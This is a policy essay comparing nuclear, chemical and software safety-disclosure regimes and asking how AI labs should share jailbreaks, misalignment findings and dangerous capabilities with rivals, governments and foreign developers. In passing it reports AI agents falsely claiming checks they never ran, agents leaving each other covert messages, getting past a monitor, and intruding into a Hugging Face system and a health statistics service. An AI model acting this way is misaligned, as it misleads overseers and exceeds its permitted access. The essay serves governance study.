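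*The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission), describes earlier warnings from three people. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had made the reactor, wrote in an internal memo that the same mistake at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel, and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pointed out the danger in January 1978. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, also identified the problem, and both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC received the analysis. Neither the company nor the NRC told the utilities. Such valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the company had not told its customers about that either.

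On March 28, 1979, thirteen months after the engineer's memo, a valve stuck open at another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators saw the water level rise and cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was uncovered and badly damaged. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the pumps alone. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, later defended the crew in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. Little radiation escaped, and one estimate put expected extra cancer deaths at 0.7, but the accident cost at least $1 billion.

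The Kemeny Commission blamed a lack of "closure". People raised safety problems and studied them, but nobody saw the problems through to a solution or made sure that the lessons reached the plants. Babcock & Wilcox had some reason to keep quiet about trouble with its own reactors, but the warning also stalled at the NRC, which had no such reason. The NRC had no systematic way to look for patterns in the reports it collected, and its staff could postpone a difficult problem by labelling it "generic", meaning common to many plants. A lab that reports a finding only to a government agency is relying on the agency to follow it up and pass it on, which the NRC failed to do in 1978.

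### The operators inspect each other

By the end of 1979, American utilities with nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its event-reporting system, which began the next year, addressed the Davis-Besse problem. Plants report malfunctions and mistakes to INPO, whose staff pick out the events that could happen elsewhere. INPO then sends every member an account of what went wrong and what to do about it. When its reviewers next visit a plant, they check whether managers have acted on the advice. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange jailbreaks, but nothing public suggests that anyone checks whether the recipients have fixed their models.

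The visits are peer reviews, in which INPO's staff and experienced people from other utilities watch a plant at work and grade it. INPO keeps the reports from the public so that plant staff will speak frankly, although NRC inspectors can read them at the plants. But it tells the industry's chief executives how each other's plants scored, which embarrasses those with the lowest scores.

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) draws on well over a hundred interviews to explain why this arrangement worked. Rees calls it "communitarian regulation", meaning that an industry develops its own standards of conduct and its members hold each other to them. The title refers to the utilities' position after Three Mile Island, when an accident at any one of them could ruin the others.

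INPO's peer pressure also had government power behind it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), a study of the chemical industry, quotes Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It reports that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. Both times the NRC then inspected the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. INPO can also complain directly to a utility's board. After the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty, INPO's president wrote to the utility's directors criticising its senior management, and the chairman soon retired.

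Insurers add to the pressure. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that the utilities own, requires its members to belong to INPO. Mutual insurance also gives each company a direct financial interest in the others' safety. Suppose five AI labs insured one another and each had a 1% chance a year of causing a $10 billion accident. Each would pay a fifth of every claim, or $2 billion, so its four rivals' accidents would cost it an expected $80 million a year (4 × 1% × $2 billion). A warning that halved the rivals' risk would save the lab that sent it $40 million a year, 800 times the cost of the $50,000 briefing imagined earlier.

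The timing of premiums also seems to matter. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, American nuclear operators have had to insure each other against major accidents since 1975, but under that law they pay only after an accident. They created an effective body to police themselves only after they had been through Three Mile Island and begun paying premiums in advance.

### How well the nuclear system works

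Every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to INPO, although membership is voluntary. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, calling INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". It also cites 1998 MIT research which found that INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, an INPO executive told the American Nuclear Society that the industry had beaten its target every year in a campaign to halve the number of smaller events that can precede serious ones.

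It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. The system has also missed problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than a centimetre of steel to hold in the cooling water. The industry had known for years that boric acid could do this. The plant's managers had been warned but did not act, and INPO's reviewers had not made them.

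INPO is having trouble recruiting newcomers. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's supplier scheme. One startup thought it was too early to commit, and another, Oklo, which has had support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, hoped to join within the year. A consultant and former NRC official told Camacho that companies trying to make money will question anything that doesn't directly add to profits. Nieh has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer NRC inspections. If Rees is right that this culture depended partly on fear of the regulator, the NRC could weaken the culture by relying on it too much.

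The Soviet Union had a failure similar to the one at Davis-Besse. In 1983 engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania noticed that inserting the control rods, which should slow a reactor down, could briefly speed up reactors of that design. Chernobyl used the same design, but its operators' instructions did not account for the effect, and one of its reactors exploded in April 1986. In 1989 nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which extended event reports and peer reviews to plants around the world. However, no international regulator can close a plant that ignores WANO's advice. TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima plant, was a member when three reactors there melted down in 2011.

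### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In 1984 a Union Carbide safety team warned that a runaway reaction could occur in the tanks of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, at the company's plant in West Virginia. The American company did not send the warning to its Indian subsidiary's plant at Bhopal, which stored the same chemical. That December a runaway reaction at Bhopal released toxic gas that killed thousands of people.

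In response, American chemical companies funded the Center for Chemical Process Safety, which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, a professional body, set up in 1985. The Center publishes technical guidelines and a free monthly page, the *Process Safety Beacon*, which explains one accident and its lessons to plant workers. It also runs an incident database for companies that contribute reports of their own. This arrangement resembles the earlier proposal that labs share warnings freely but methods only under agreed terms.

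The other response, Responsible Care, came from the industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, in October 1989. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that only people living near a plant told one company from another. The association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its six codes covered more than 100 management practices, including meetings where companies exchanged methods, but set no targets for results. Each company graded its own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

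### Did Responsible Care work?

King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care made its members cleaner. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals, to follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Members were larger than average and owned about a third of the facilities.

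King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, based on the smallest spill that a company must report to the government. This threshold is one pound for the most dangerous chemicals and 5,000 pounds for the mildest, so a pound of the first kind counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the second. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit each year. They scored each facility by the gap between this estimate and its actual emissions, and each company by the average of its facilities' scores, weighted by facility size.

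Companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were more likely to join, as were large and well-known ones. In the main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test could draw only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years, and its rate of improvement rose after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before the programme began. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, which informed outsiders should administer.

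These results call for caution because the models explained little of the variation between companies, and members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. The study also measured pollution, not whether companies warned each other of hazards. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants but had fewer accidents. Since shared warnings should prevent accidents, Responsible Care may have done better at sharing warnings than its pollution record suggests.

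The industry tightened the programme. In 2002, an industry spokesman told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that a new management system had replaced the codes and that a new security programme required outside verification. King has since argued that successful programmes usually combine outside checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation (*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Tuck School of Business).

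### A secret that rivals kept together

Decades earlier, the same trade association, then called the Manufacturing Chemists Association, had helped competitors share a warning and hide it from everyone else. The warning concerned vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. *Vinyl chloride*, a chapter by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues for the European Environment Agency, reconstructs the story largely from the companies' internal papers. In 1954 the association in effect set a limit of 500 parts per million in workplace air. By 1961 company toxicologists were privately recommending no more than 50.

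In the early 1970s, European manufacturers helped pay for animal experiments on vinyl chloride by the Italian scientist Cesare Maltoni. He found liver and kidney cancers in animals that had breathed the gas at 250 parts per million, half the permitted level. Dow and other American companies signed an agreement in 1972 to keep the results secret. When the European and American companies met in Washington that November, a representative of the British company ICI had the tables cleared of paper so nobody could take notes.

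In January 1973 the US government's workplace health institute formally requested all information on the hazards of vinyl chloride. When the association's representatives met its officials on July 17, they mentioned an earlier experiment that had caused cancer at 30,000 parts per million, but not Maltoni's finding of cancer at a level that workers could legally breathe. Three days later, in a confidential letter titled *Vinyl Chloride Research Program*, the association's vice president, Best (1973), told the companies that the presentation had been "well received and appreciated". The government learned of the danger to people in January 1974, when the manufacturer B. F. Goodrich reported that three of its workers had died of a very rare liver cancer. Within months regulators had cut the legal limit to 50 parts per million and then to one. Complying cost about $278 million, although the industry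 had predicted up to $90 billion.

Soffritti and colleagues count 103 cases of this cancer among exposed workers worldwide from 1974 to 1983. Most of them had probably breathed the gas for years before 1972, so the fourteen months of secrecy can't explain many of these cases. Ignoring the toxicologists in the 1960s did more harm. Maltoni had also described the results at a conference in Bologna in April 1973, though regulators don't seem to have noticed. Even so, the companies had agreed to leave workers in danger after they knew about the risk. The historian David Rosner, who studied the papers with Gerald Markowitz, told PBS that the companies never expected historians to see inside their trade association.

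Vinyl chloride makers on two continents warned one another about the cancers and knew of them more than a year before any worker did. Like the carmakers in the smog case, they cooperated in a way that harmed the public. The case shows why a lab can't meet a duty to the public simply by telling other labs. Any agreement between labs to keep findings confidential should leave each member free to tell the government. The Frontier Model Forum has not published its agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether it allows this.

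### How the labs compare

The table compares the two industries, at the time each set up its safety programme, with the frontier labs now.

| | American nuclear operators, 1979 | American chemical companies, 1989 | Frontier labs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct competition | Little | Strong | Very strong |
| One company's accident harms the rest | Severely | Considerably | To some extent |
| Regulator behind the club | Yes, with power to close plants | Pollution laws, but nobody enforcing the codes | Few powers |
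| Standardised technology | A few reactor types, in use for decades | Many different processes | Similar methods, but new models every few months |

The biggest difference between nuclear utilities and AI labs is competition. In 1979 most American utilities had a local monopoly, so a company that admitted a mistake to the others could not lose customers to them. The economist Catherine Hausman found that safety did not get worse when many nuclear plants later passed to owners that had to compete, which suggests that an established arrangement for sharing safety information can survive competition. But power plants all sell the same electricity, whereas an AI lab that hides a flaw may win customers by claiming that its model is safer.

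The labs share a reputation to some extent. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and by the end of September six companies had signed the Accord. But a shared reputation doesn't reliably lead to openness, since the vinyl chloride makers kept secrets to protect theirs. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by working on public opinion instead of on the problem. Nuclear operators had less room to do this because the NRC kept inspectors at their plants.

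Scholars of AI governance have focused on this difference in outside oversight. Askell and colleagues suggested in 2019 that INPO had outperformed Responsible Care because a regulator could monitor and punish its members. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI and rates industry self-regulation without an independent certifier the weakest. That approach receives the only three "blocks" ratings, because three of the measures need a trusted outsider to vouch for the results. The paper's definition of self-regulation excludes industry bodies that set up accredited laboratories or independent auditors, which could score better, so the criticism might not apply to the labs' planned Standards Authority if it gets independent auditors. RAND, which studied security rules in the nuclear, chemical and other industries, also doubts that self-regulation is adequate under competitive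 pressure.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls the Frontier Model Forum a possible "germ" of an AI version of INPO, but with "a very long way to go". It proposes that governments require labs to carry insurance, preferably from a mutual company that the labs would own together and that would set their safety standards. This would give the labs' club some of the enforcement power that INPO gets from nuclear insurers. The arrangement could also shield the labs from antitrust claims over safety practices, since the government would have approved the club. It wouldn't settle who regulates an insurer owned by the companies it checks.

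Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power and conclude that voluntary schemes can play an important part in AI safety, partly because the companies have the expertise. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers who look to nuclear safety rules for ideas about domestic AI regulation are generally optimistic, though they see obstacles, including the difficulty of seeing inside AI models and defining exactly what counts as safe.

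Event reports would be harder for AI labs to write than for nuclear plants. Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island had reactors from the same maker, so a report on the stuck valve at Davis-Besse would have told operators at Three Mile Island what to look for. Rival labs' models are less alike and don't share every flaw. A reactor also runs for decades, so a report on it stays useful for a long time, while a lab may replace a model within months. Reports on training methods would stay useful longer than reports on particular models, so the labs could start with those. They would also have to agree on what counts as an event. An open valve is easy to recognise, but OpenAI's staff saw agents leaving each other messages in May 2026 and did not treat it as a warning until July.

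## Publishing, telling rivals directly or going through a government

A lab can share a finding by publishing it, writing to its rivals, sending it through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, or reporting it to a government clearinghouse, a trusted office that receives hazard reports and passes them to those who need them. The vinyl chloride makers told their competitors but left workers in danger. The engineers' warnings about Davis-Besse stalled at a regulator. The right channel depends mostly on who could use the information and whether they would use it to protect people or to harm them.

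### Who could misuse a finding

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the term "information hazard" in a 2011 paper, distinguished dangerous details from dangerous ideas. For example, someone could use the genome of a deadly virus to build the virus. An idea can be dangerous even without such details, because people who learn of it know what to try.

A jailbreak class is dangerous to publish in detail because an attacker can use a working example the same afternoon, while a lab may need weeks to build a defence. Publishing a misalignment pattern is usually safer. Learning that agents report checks they never ran doesn't help an attacker, because the agents misbehave without anyone's help. Rival labs can look for the faulty reward, and a hospital that uses such agents can rerun their checks, which it wouldn't know to do if the lab told only its rivals. Some misalignment findings do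 contain risky details, such as how agents got past a monitor, but a lab can usually leave those out.

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe made this point more generally in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), arguing that publication is good or bad depending on whether it helps defenders or attackers more. They also warned AI researchers against simply copying the norms of computer security, where openness works well partly because companies can usually patch their software.

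### The four channels compared

| Channel | Speed | Reach | Danger of a leak | Accountability to the public | Legal exposure of the finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Days, once managers approve | Everyone, including attackers | Certain, by design | High | Little antitrust risk, but plaintiffs can quote it |
| Direct notification | Hours, if the lab knows whom to call | Labs the finder chooses | Grows with each recipient | None unless someone publishes later | Small if the message is technical |
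| Industry body | Hours to weeks | Members | Similar, but with agreed rules | Low if its terms are private | Small under fixed rules, larger if members shut out a rival |
| Government clearinghouse | Days to months | Whomever officials choose | Adds officials, who may have secure systems | Indirect, through legislators and courts | The report may lead to an investigation or new restrictions |

Telling more companies about a jailbreak lets more of them respond to it, but also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking it, the risk of a leak is 2% with one recipient, about 10% with five and about 55% with 40. A clearinghouse could limit the number of recipients by sending each report only to developers whose models probably have the flaw, but it would need to know a lot about those models.

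An industry body can also set rules in advance for how recipients may use a warning. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), members may use what they receive only for listed purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. That should partly reassure a developer worried that sharing a finding will help a competitor's product.

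The Frontier Model Forum keeps this exchange separate from government reporting. In slides for a May 2026 workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), it said that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. It argues in an issue brief that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to reporting duties. That worry is realistic, but if the two stay separate, a hazard known to all six members might never reach anyone accountable to the public unless members remain free to report it themselves.

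### How software companies disclose a flaw

Computer security researchers have worked for decades on how to warn people about a weakness without helping attackers. Their usual answer is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the affected companies privately and gives them time to fix the weakness before publishing.

1. The finder writes privately to the company that makes the software, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce the flaw.
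2. The company confirms the flaw, judges how serious it is and obtains a standard reference number, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same problem.
3. The finder sets a deadline. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in other companies' software as well as Google's, normally allows 90 days, but only seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.
4. The company writes a patch, tests it and releases it with a short public notice.
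5. Users install the patch.
6. The finder publishes the technical details, often some weeks after the patch so that slower users can catch up.

The deadline gives the company a reason to hurry, since it knows the finder will publish whether or not the patch is ready. Without a deadline, the company could acknowledge the report and never fix the flaw.

If a flaw affects many companies, the finder may ask a coordinator to contact them all and hold them to a common publication date. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988. Coordination doesn't always reach everyone affected. In June 2017 Google researchers told Intel and other chipmakers about Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processors that could expose private data on most of the world's computers. The companies worked on fixes in secret for seven months, until press reports forced them to publish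 several days early, in January 2018. Intel had not told the US government, which learned of the flaws from the news, as did some smaller cloud companies. Their largest competitors had had months to prepare.

### When there is no patch

In 2023 researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities applied the software industry's disclosure procedure to a rival's AI model. They had found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat a single word forever, would eventually print text it had memorised in training, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on August 30 and published on November 28, after the customary 90 days. OpenAI could block the prompt, but the researchers pointed out that this did not fix the underlying weakness, which is that language models memorise some of their training data.

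A disclosure deadline makes less sense when nobody can promise a fix. If a lab publishes a biological jailbreak after 90 days and its rivals still have no defence, it helps attackers. If it sets no deadline, rivals can delay dealing with the problem indefinitely. As a compromise, the lab could disclose after 90 days that this class of jailbreak exists and which developers have no defence against it, but withhold the prompts for longer. That would embarrass slow developers without helping attackers much.

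What counts as "fixed" also has to change, because retraining a model can take months. A lab may have to rely on a filter, restrict some accounts or delay a release, and each of these reduces the danger without removing it. The finder should therefore report how often the attack works, under which conditions and against which safeguards.

The finder's biggest problem may be working out whom to tell. A software flaw normally belongs to an identifiable product, but a jailbreak may work on models from developers the finder has never tested. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that when outside researchers find a flaw in an AI system, reporting it to one company isn't enough, because it may also affect other providers' systems. They proposed a standard report form, disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and shared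 infrastructure that would route each report to every developer it might concern. Labs that find flaws in their own models could use the same system. They wouldn't have to guess who else is vulnerable, and small developers would get the warning at the same time as large ones.

Joe O'Brien and colleagues had proposed a government version a year earlier, in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). Under their plan, labs and outside testers would report evidence of dangerous capabilities to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the serious ones to "defenders", such as biosecurity agencies or companies that run vulnerable networks. The plan suits a capability that no lab can patch, because the people who need to act often work outside the AI industry. It works less well for a training flaw, since the defenders are then the rival labs.

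### What governments receive now

No government yet runs a clearinghouse that regularly passes one lab's findings to another. The five closest schemes had the following status in early December 2026.

| Scheme | What it receives | Can rivals learn of it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Findings and model access that labs provide by agreement | Only through its own guidance, or with the lab's consent | Operating |
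| UK AI Security Institute | Results of its own tests, and material from labs and researchers | Through published research and overall trends | Operating, without power to demand access |
| California's SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of internal risk assessments | Not from the reports; an annual anonymised summary | In force since January 2026; first summary due from January 2027 |
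| EU code of practice | Risk reports on the most capable models, and reports of serious incidents | Confidentiality rules limit this | In use, with EU enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| US AI information-sharing and analysis centre | Threats to AI systems and infrastructure | Yes, that would be its purpose | Apparently still planned |

CAISI, part of NIST, is the American office with the most access to the labs' models. But the federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to reveal a company's secrets without legal authority. CAISI can therefore tell every developer to test for a type of flaw, but it would need permission to share the method of the company that found it.

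SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. California may forward the reports to the governor, legislators, state agencies and the federal government. The law does not list other developers as recipients, and the reports are exempt from public records requests.

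The EU code allows between two and 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. Meta refused to sign the code, but the EU's AI Act separately requires the company to report serious incidents.

All these deadlines depend on an incident, and the findings that rivals most need to hear about usually come earlier. SB 53 does cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour materially increases catastrophic risk. It probably would not cover a model that tells customers it ran a check it never ran (case A), or a jailbreak found by the lab's own testers (case B) if nobody had been hurt. A dangerous capability in an unreleased model (case C) might appear in a quarterly risk summary to California, but that could be months after the discovery.

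In July 2025, the Trump administration proposed an AI information-sharing and analysis centre led by the Department of Homeland Security. Madhavi Singh, a competition scholar, argues that a supervised centre would spare AI companies from building private groups. The plan focuses on security threats to critical infrastructure, so unless officials widen it, the centre may handle jailbreaks but not models that misbehave without an attacker's involvement.

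### Two cryptographic findings, two channels

In November and December 2026 Anthropic disclosed two kinds of cryptographic weakness in different ways. One concerned lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. On November 16 Anthropic gave its results to several outside cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), according to the group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG advises on how to disclose a cryptographic break and tell those it affects (Wheatley, *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation*, 2026). Anthropic also told the US government. It published the results on November 30, and CIRG released its assessment the same day.

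The group found that the new attack would need a large quantum computer and, against the current standards, far more computation than known attacks. The attack still weakened confidence in the long-term security of one family of lattices. Publishing it therefore gave standards bodies a reason to develop alternatives while helping attackers very little. Anthropic also reported that it had failed to find a better way to attack those systems with ordinary computers. The group urged labs to routinely share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent.

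Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement of December 5 described the second kind of weakness, which affects cryptography already in use. The companies told the US government about it, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Anthropic wrote in the statement that the companies had consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when".

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks between the labs and the administration began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, that their models were advancing unexpectedly fast in the relevant mathematics. The administration asked the labs to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. On December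 2 American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed weaknesses in some systems now in use. In OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare and Microsoft, backed the government's call for a faster move to the new standards. The statement does not reveal what any of them had been told.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). There is no public evidence that other labs, such as Meta and xAI, heard before the announcement. It is also not public whether the independent cryptographers who had reviewed the lattice results saw this work, or whether the operators of the weakened systems know more than the public does.

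### Was it right to tell the government first?

The case for telling the government before rivals is strong. The weaknesses are in the mathematics that protects the internet, which a competing lab can't repair. Replacements already exist, so operators can switch without learning what is wrong with the old systems. A warning without evidence therefore provides most of the protection, which is seldom true of a jailbreak. A government can also reach banks, the armed forces and equipment makers that would not take instructions from an AI company.

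The NSA has a conflict of interest, though, because its own codebreakers can exploit a weakness in widely used cryptography. The agency used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for spying and kept it secret for more than five years. It told Microsoft in early 2017, after losing control of its hacking tools. Microsoft issued a patch that March, but in May the WannaCry attack used the flaw to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. The cryptography case seems to have gone better so far, since the NSA issued a public warning within months. Even so, a lab that reports such a finding should also tell an agency whose only job is defence, and should ask for a publication date.

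The delay also gave adversaries more time to collect encrypted data. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports an NSA warning that adversaries are collecting this data now to read later. Some of the delay was probably unavoidable while experts checked the results, but outsiders can't judge how much because the companies have withheld the dates.

The vagueness of the public warning caused trouble too. The NSA's guidance lists encryption methods to remove but does not identify any as weakened by the new discoveries. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes how people who lacked information came to fear imminent attacks on banks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that mixed messages confused even security experts while cryptocurrency prices plunged. Without revealing anything more about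 the mathematics, the labs and the agencies could have issued a joint statement on December 2 that included the reassurance the labs gave three days later.

The treatment of rival labs is harder to defend. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening safeguards so that their models won't help anyone develop new attacks on common cryptography. A competitor with a similarly capable model needs the same safeguards, but had less reason to build them while the discovery was secret. Through CAISI, the two labs could have asked every developer near the frontier to test for this ability and restrict access to it, without naming an algorithm. The request would have hinted that such attacks were possible, and a recipient might have leaked it or started looking for the weaknesses. Warning a lab that was about to release a strong mathematical model was probably worth that risk. After December 2 the possibility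 was public, so there was little reason not to brief the other labs on safeguards. CAISI may have done some of this privately.

A lab that reports to a government may also lose control of its own research. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the agency was considering tighter restrictions. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), supports caution about disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because adversaries may make the same discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that. If officials restrict only the labs that come forward, other labs will learn not to report, so any limits should apply equally to labs that have reported nothing.

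### Channels for the three cases

In case A, where the model reports checks it never ran, the lab should publish the warning, the evidence and the fix. It should also message the safety teams at rival labs the same day, since a busy engineer may miss a paper. Going through a government first would only add delay, though regulators of hospitals or banks that use such agents should get a copy.

In case B, the jailbreak class for biological weapons, the lab that finds the weakness should start by notifying rivals directly. It should send the details to named people at the few labs whose models probably have the weakness, over a channel the Forum has already approved. It should send the same report to CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, which can test whether the attack works on models the lab can't access. The lab could send a vaguer notice to developers it doesn't trust with the details.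 Once defences are in place, it can publish a general description, but it may never be safe to publish the prompts.

In case C, the unexpected dangerous capability, the lab should first tell a government body that can reach defenders, and then help those defenders directly. Anthropic did something close to this in 2026 after Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of software flaws. According to Singh, the company kept the model from the public and gave more than 40 companies access to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The group, Project Glasswing, included Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Meta. Singh warns that choosing participants this way could become an unlawful means of shutting out competitors, and suggests asking the Justice Department to review the arrangement, as it did quickly for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic.

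Rivals should be told about the capability when they are about to release a model that may also have it. The lab and the government should also agree at the start on a date to reconsider the secrecy, and give an outside group such as CIRG enough access to argue for ending it. If officials let that date pass without acting, the lab should warn another agency or the defenders directly.

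## Whether foreign, adversary-state and open-weight developers must be warned

When Microsoft found the Skeleton Key jailbreak in 2024, it warned foreign as well as American competitors, including Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. Nobody seems to have thought this odd. Few American companies would feel as free to warn DeepSeek in China.

Arguments about warning foreign and open-weight developers often fail to distinguish three groups. Allied developers, such as Mistral, work under governments friendly to the United States. Adversary-state developers work under governments the United States treats as hostile. Of the countries named in the July antitrust bill, only China has labs near the frontier. Open-weight developers let anyone download their models and can be in any country. The groups overlap, since DeepSeek is both an adversary-state and an open-weight developer, and Mistral is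 both allied and open-weight. Meta, an American company, has also released open-weight models.

### The people at risk

The duty of easy rescue is owed to the people a flaw endangers, and the developer's nationality doesn't change how much danger they are in. Even Miller's doubts about duties to distant strangers don't justify warning only domestic developers, since a lab in San Francisco is no more likely to meet a faulty model's victims in Ohio than in Chengdu.

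The argument from joint responsibility also applies across borders, because American and Chinese labs push each other to move faster. Adversarial distillation may add a more direct link, since a rival that copied a model's abilities may also have copied some of its flaws. The lab whose outputs were taken didn't consent, but the owner of a stolen car with failing brakes should still tell someone, for the sake of pedestrians.

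Harm may also spread beyond the developer's country. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during a training and evaluation exercise. Americans also use Chinese models. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council about the July break-in. Delangue said his team tried to defend its servers with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used an open-weight Chinese model. A serious flaw in that model would have affected an American company.

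Even an American lab that cared only about Americans would often have reason to warn. In the earlier example, a $50,000 briefing prevented five expected deaths. If the victims were spread evenly across the world's population, about 4% of them would be American, or 0.2 expected deaths. At $13 million per death prevented, the briefing would still be worth $2.6 million.

### Reasons to stop at an adversary's border

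Few of the reasons for withholding a warning apply to allied developers, and the serious objections concern China. A French lab may leak or compete hard, but so may an American one, and the same precautions work for both.

One objection to warning adversary-state developers is that safer models make their armies stronger. The fix in case A, where a model reports checks it never ran, would also make a military agent more dependable. The objection has some force against sharing methods but is weak against a warning about deception, since nobody is safer if a hostile army's software reports radar checks that never took place.

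Another concern is that the recipient might use the finding as a weapon. Since September 2021, China has required companies to report software flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. That November, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a serious flaw in Log4j, free software that runs on many servers, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. The report was a valuable warning to the world, but the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told it promptly. It isn't clear that a jailbreak counts as a flaw under the rules, but an American lab has to assume that whatever it tells a Chinese lab in confidence may reach the Chinese state.

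Distillation has deepened the distrust. On September 8, 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with their government's knowledge. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that China called the accusation groundless. According to Just Security, a White House official has also said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop its Kimi K3. A lab has good reason not to share commercially valuable methods with a company it believes has stolen from it. It has less reason to withhold a warning, because the people who use Kimi K3 had no part in any theft. The complaint that Chinese labs send no warnings back is likewise a weaker reason to withhold warnings than methods, and those labs do publish some safety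 work. In July 2025, for example, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory released tests of leading models for risks that included biological misuse, deception and self-replication.

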